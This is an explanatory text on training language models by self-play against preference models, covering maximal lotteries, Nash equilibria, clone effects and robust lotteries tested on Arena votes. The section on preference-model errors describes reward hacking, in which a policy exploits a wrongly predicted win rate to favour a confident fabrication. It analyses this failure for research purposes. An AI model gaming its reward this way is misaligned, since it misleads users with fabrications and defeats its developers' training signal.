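The aim of self-play is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. When both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. A margin is twice the win probability minus one, so the same policy is optimal whether the payoff is the margin or the win probability.

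Unlike a reward model, a preference model estimates each pair separately. With enough data, its prediction for red against blue doesn't depend on how often green appeared. It can also represent a cycle.

With a penalty of weight λ for each player, the game has exactly one equilibrium. The rearrangement that solved the RLHF objective also gives the form of this policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(B*(y) / λ) / Z, where B*(y) = Σ_z π*(z) · P(y ≻ z).

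This is the RLHF formula with a Borda score as the reward, except that the competitors z come from the final policy itself instead of an earlier dataset. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always the best one.

In the colour example, suppose the starting model writes the three colours equally often and λ is 0.05. If the rewards are fixed Borda scores against the starting model's samples, the trained policy writes red 79% of the time and blue 21%. At the equilibrium, the policy instead writes blue about 83% of the time, red 15% and green less than 3%.

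### How a policy can be its own opponent

Training two policies against each other tends to be unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training one policy against itself is enough. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, draws several responses from the policy, compares every pair, and sets each response's reward to the share of the others it beats.

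The proof uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let p_t be the policy in round t, and let the loss from playing p in that round be −M(p, p_t), the negative of p's expected margin over the current policy. A policy has a margin of zero over itself, so the algorithm's own losses add up to zero. If its regret after T rounds is at most R(T), then for every fixed policy p,

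Σ_t M(p, p_t) ≤ R(T).

Dividing by T shows that no policy's expected margin over the average of p₁, …, p_T exceeds R(T)/T. This bound shrinks to zero as T grows, so the average policy approaches a maximal lottery.

In the colour example, self-play starting from equal shares first favours red, as RLHF does, but switches to blue once green falls below 20% of the samples. Standard RLHF needed a new round of comparisons to switch, whereas self-play makes new comparisons at every step.

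The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, and when preferences form a cycle, the latest policy may keep circling. Storing every past version of a large model is impractical. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, therefore uses an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model. They prove that when each response's probability can vary freely, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game. A second version, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of past parameters as the opponent.

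### Tests against standard RLHF

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory in 2025 on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. They asked it for its favourite colour and simulated voters' choices between the answers, with 2,048 comparisons for each population of voters. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play.

| Simulated voters | RLHF | Self-play |
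|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same five, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters in a majority cycle | One arbitrary colour, here green | About 33% each |

These results match the theory, but the task was very easy for self-play. There were three possible answers, and the method looked up the voters' win rates in the data instead of relying on a neural network's predictions. Neither method used a KL penalty. The experiment confirms that self-play can find a maximal lottery when the win rates are known, but it provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

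Swamy and colleagues had earlier compared self-play with reward models on simulated control tasks. Self-play needed fewer samples, and when groups of simulated raters produced cyclic preferences, the reward-based method always ended with a deterministic policy. Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summaries, with another language model as the judge.

### When near-copies change the lottery

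Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of a candidate can change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery picks A with certainty. The model then writes B′, a slight variation on B. If 51% prefer B′ to A and 51% prefer B to B′, the three candidates form a cycle, and the lottery picks each with probability one third.

| | Against A | Against B | Against B′ |
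|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| B | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| B′ | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

The three options now form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a probability of one third. A's probability has fallen from 100% and B's has risen from 0%, although a majority prefers B to B′. Making B′ more like B does not prevent this shift if A's lead over B is smaller too. The lottery is the same with margins of 0.0002 as with margins of 0.02, because it depends only on the ratios between margins.

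This can happen only if the contest was already very close. If 60% of people preferred A to B, a near-copy of B that moved the figure by two points would still lose to A, and A would keep all the probability. More generally, when a slate has a unique maximal lottery, a close enough copy barely changes the other options' shares. But no single distance is close enough for every slate, so a developer who merges responses above a similarity threshold can't be sure that the remaining near-copies are harmless.

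### A bare majority takes everything

With two options, a maximal lottery puts all its probability on the one that more than half the voters prefer. In the earlier example, it would therefore always pick the insult that 51 of 100 voters preferred. Random dictatorship would pick it 51% of the time, and the proportional veto core would let the minority block it.

Brandl and colleagues show that this follows from the axioms, which require majority rule on any pair of options. Anyone who wants a proportional lottery has to give up one of the axioms. They also cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and William Gehrlein, which found that majority rule on two options produced higher expected voter satisfaction than a proportional lottery, though higher average satisfaction is a poor justification to offer a minority that always loses.

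Swamy and colleagues criticize reward models for choosing one side when the population is evenly divided. A maximal lottery only partly avoids this. In an exact tie every mixture is maximal, including one that puts all the probability on one side's preferred response, and if one side's support is estimated at 50.1%, its response gets all the probability. A KL penalty makes this shift more gradual. If the starting model writes two responses equally often, λ is 0.05 and 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium policy writes the first 55% of the time.

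The rule also ignores how much each person cares, except where this affects the win rates. But in Gölz and colleagues' model, no method has a better worst-case guarantee when each person makes one comparison.

### Rivals the opponent never finds

No option in the game beats a maximal lottery, but a KL constraint limits how often the players can choose some options. Gölz and colleagues model Nash learning with both players restricted to policies within the same KL divergence of the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes an excellent response once in a billion samples. With a KL limit of 5, neither player can write it more than about 27% of the time, even if everyone prefers it to every other response.

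Finding it is even harder, because if a training run draws a million responses to the prompt from the starting model, there is only a 0.1% chance that it will be among them. Even in their experiment with just three answers, Maura-Rivero and colleagues filled 10% of each training batch with randomly chosen colours to help the search.

Developers can also add rival responses from people or other models. But if a self-play method counts those responses as competitors when it computes rewards, their frequency matters again. In the colour example, red would lead again if an outside source kept green above 20% of the competitors.

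### Errors in the preference model

The quality of the equilibrium depends on how accurate the predicted win rates are. Suppose a preference model wrongly predicts that 90% of people prefer one confident fabrication to any other answer. That fabrication is then the Condorcet winner of the predicted game, and the maximal lottery always selects it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say their method leaves open how to estimate preferences and how to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward.

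Preference models also have more to learn than reward models. For 100 responses, a reward model needs to learn 99 differences between scores, while a full preference model needs a win rate for each of the 4,950 pairs. Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model barely depends on the sampling distribution, which is true when data are plentiful. With limited data, its predictions are least reliable for pairs that rarely occur, and a policy trained to win against other responses will exploit some of the errors.

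One advantage is that win rates, unlike rewards, have an upper limit of 1. In the penalized game, training can therefore raise one response's share relative to another's by at most a factor of exp(1/λ). If the starting model fabricates 0.1% of the time and λ is 0.25, fabrications cannot exceed about 5% of the equilibrium policy's output, however wrong the preference model is. If λ is 0.1, the ceiling is 96%, which gives no practical protection. The bound still rules out the failure in which heavy-tailed errors let a policy gain an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model.

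### Small shifts in the population

Munos and colleagues present stability as an advantage of Nash learning. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle among three responses. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes RLHF switch completely from one response to another, while each response's share at the Nash equilibrium stays close to a third.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite. People who write prompts in English prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. People who write in Spanish prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Within each group, every majority is 80 to 20. If 51% of the votes come from English prompts, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. If 49% do, the majorities form a cycle,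 and models 1 and 3 each get a probability of 49.5%.

The two examples differ in how close the margins are to zero. In Munos and colleagues' cycle, about two thirds of people prefer the winner of each comparison, so a small shift doesn't reverse any result. In the second example, models 1 and 3 are almost tied, and a shift of two points reverses the result.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is to plan for the worst plausible population. They replace the single table of margins with a set 𝓜 of tables that might be correct, and give each lottery the value

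V(p) = the minimum, over all tables M in 𝓜 and all options y, of Σ_x p(x) · M(x, y).

A robust lottery is one with the highest value, which makes it an ordinary maximal lottery when 𝓜 contains only one table. When 𝓜 contains several tables, the highest value may be negative, because there may be no lottery that is safe in all of them. An option that beats every other option in every table gets all the probability.

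In the English and Spanish example, if any mix of the two languages is possible, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. The table shows each lottery's lowest win rate against any of the three models.

| Lottery | English prompts | Spanish prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50% | 20% |
| One third each | 30% | 50% |
| Two thirds model 1, one third model 2 | 40% | 40% |

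Model 2 loses to model 1 in both languages, but the maximal lottery includes it because it beats model 3, the only model that beats model 1 in Spanish.

Adding weaker clones also leaves the other options' probabilities in a robust lottery unchanged. Khalaf and colleagues define a weaker clone as a variant that does no better than the original against any opponent in any of the tables. Moving the clone's probability to the original can't lower the lottery's value, and a rival gains nothing by playing the clone instead of the original. If a leaderboard used robust lotteries, a company could not lower other models' probabilities by adding older or weaker versions of its own. The result doesn't cover the near-copy B′ above, because B′ does better than B against A.

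### The test by prompt language

Khalaf and colleagues applied both kinds of lottery to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, collected between April and July 2025 for prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Its win rate in its worst language was higher than the ordinary lottery's.

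They also varied ρ, the share of the total vote weight that could shift between languages. At ρ = 0 the lottery is the ordinary one, and at ρ = 1 any mix of languages is possible. When they computed lotteries on 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest, a larger ρ raised the win rate in the worst language and slightly lowered it in the best. It also reduced overfitting. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about six points lower on the new votes than on the votes used to compute it, compared with about two points at ρ = 1. The trade-off was similar in a second dataset, which grouped annotators by ethnicity.

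The evidence that languages disagree about particular models is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues highlight the pairs of models whose order most often reverses between languages. In the top pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Claude Opus 4 on Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10) prompts and lost on English ones (54), but the vote counts are small. With 253 pairs to choose from, some would show large reversals by chance. The results on new votes are more convincing because they do not depend on selecting the most striking pairs.

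Robust lotteries violate population-consistency, because two electorates can agree on a robust lottery that their combined electorate rejects. The method also gives much power to whoever defines the groups. At ρ = 1, Chinese prompts, with 7% of the votes, can determine the result as much as English prompts, with 71%. Sampling error alone would justify a much smaller ρ. For four groups and this many votes, Khalaf and colleagues' formula gives about 0.025 at 95% confidence. Choosing a larger ρ requires a judgment about how far the population might change, or about how much a small group's worst case should count.
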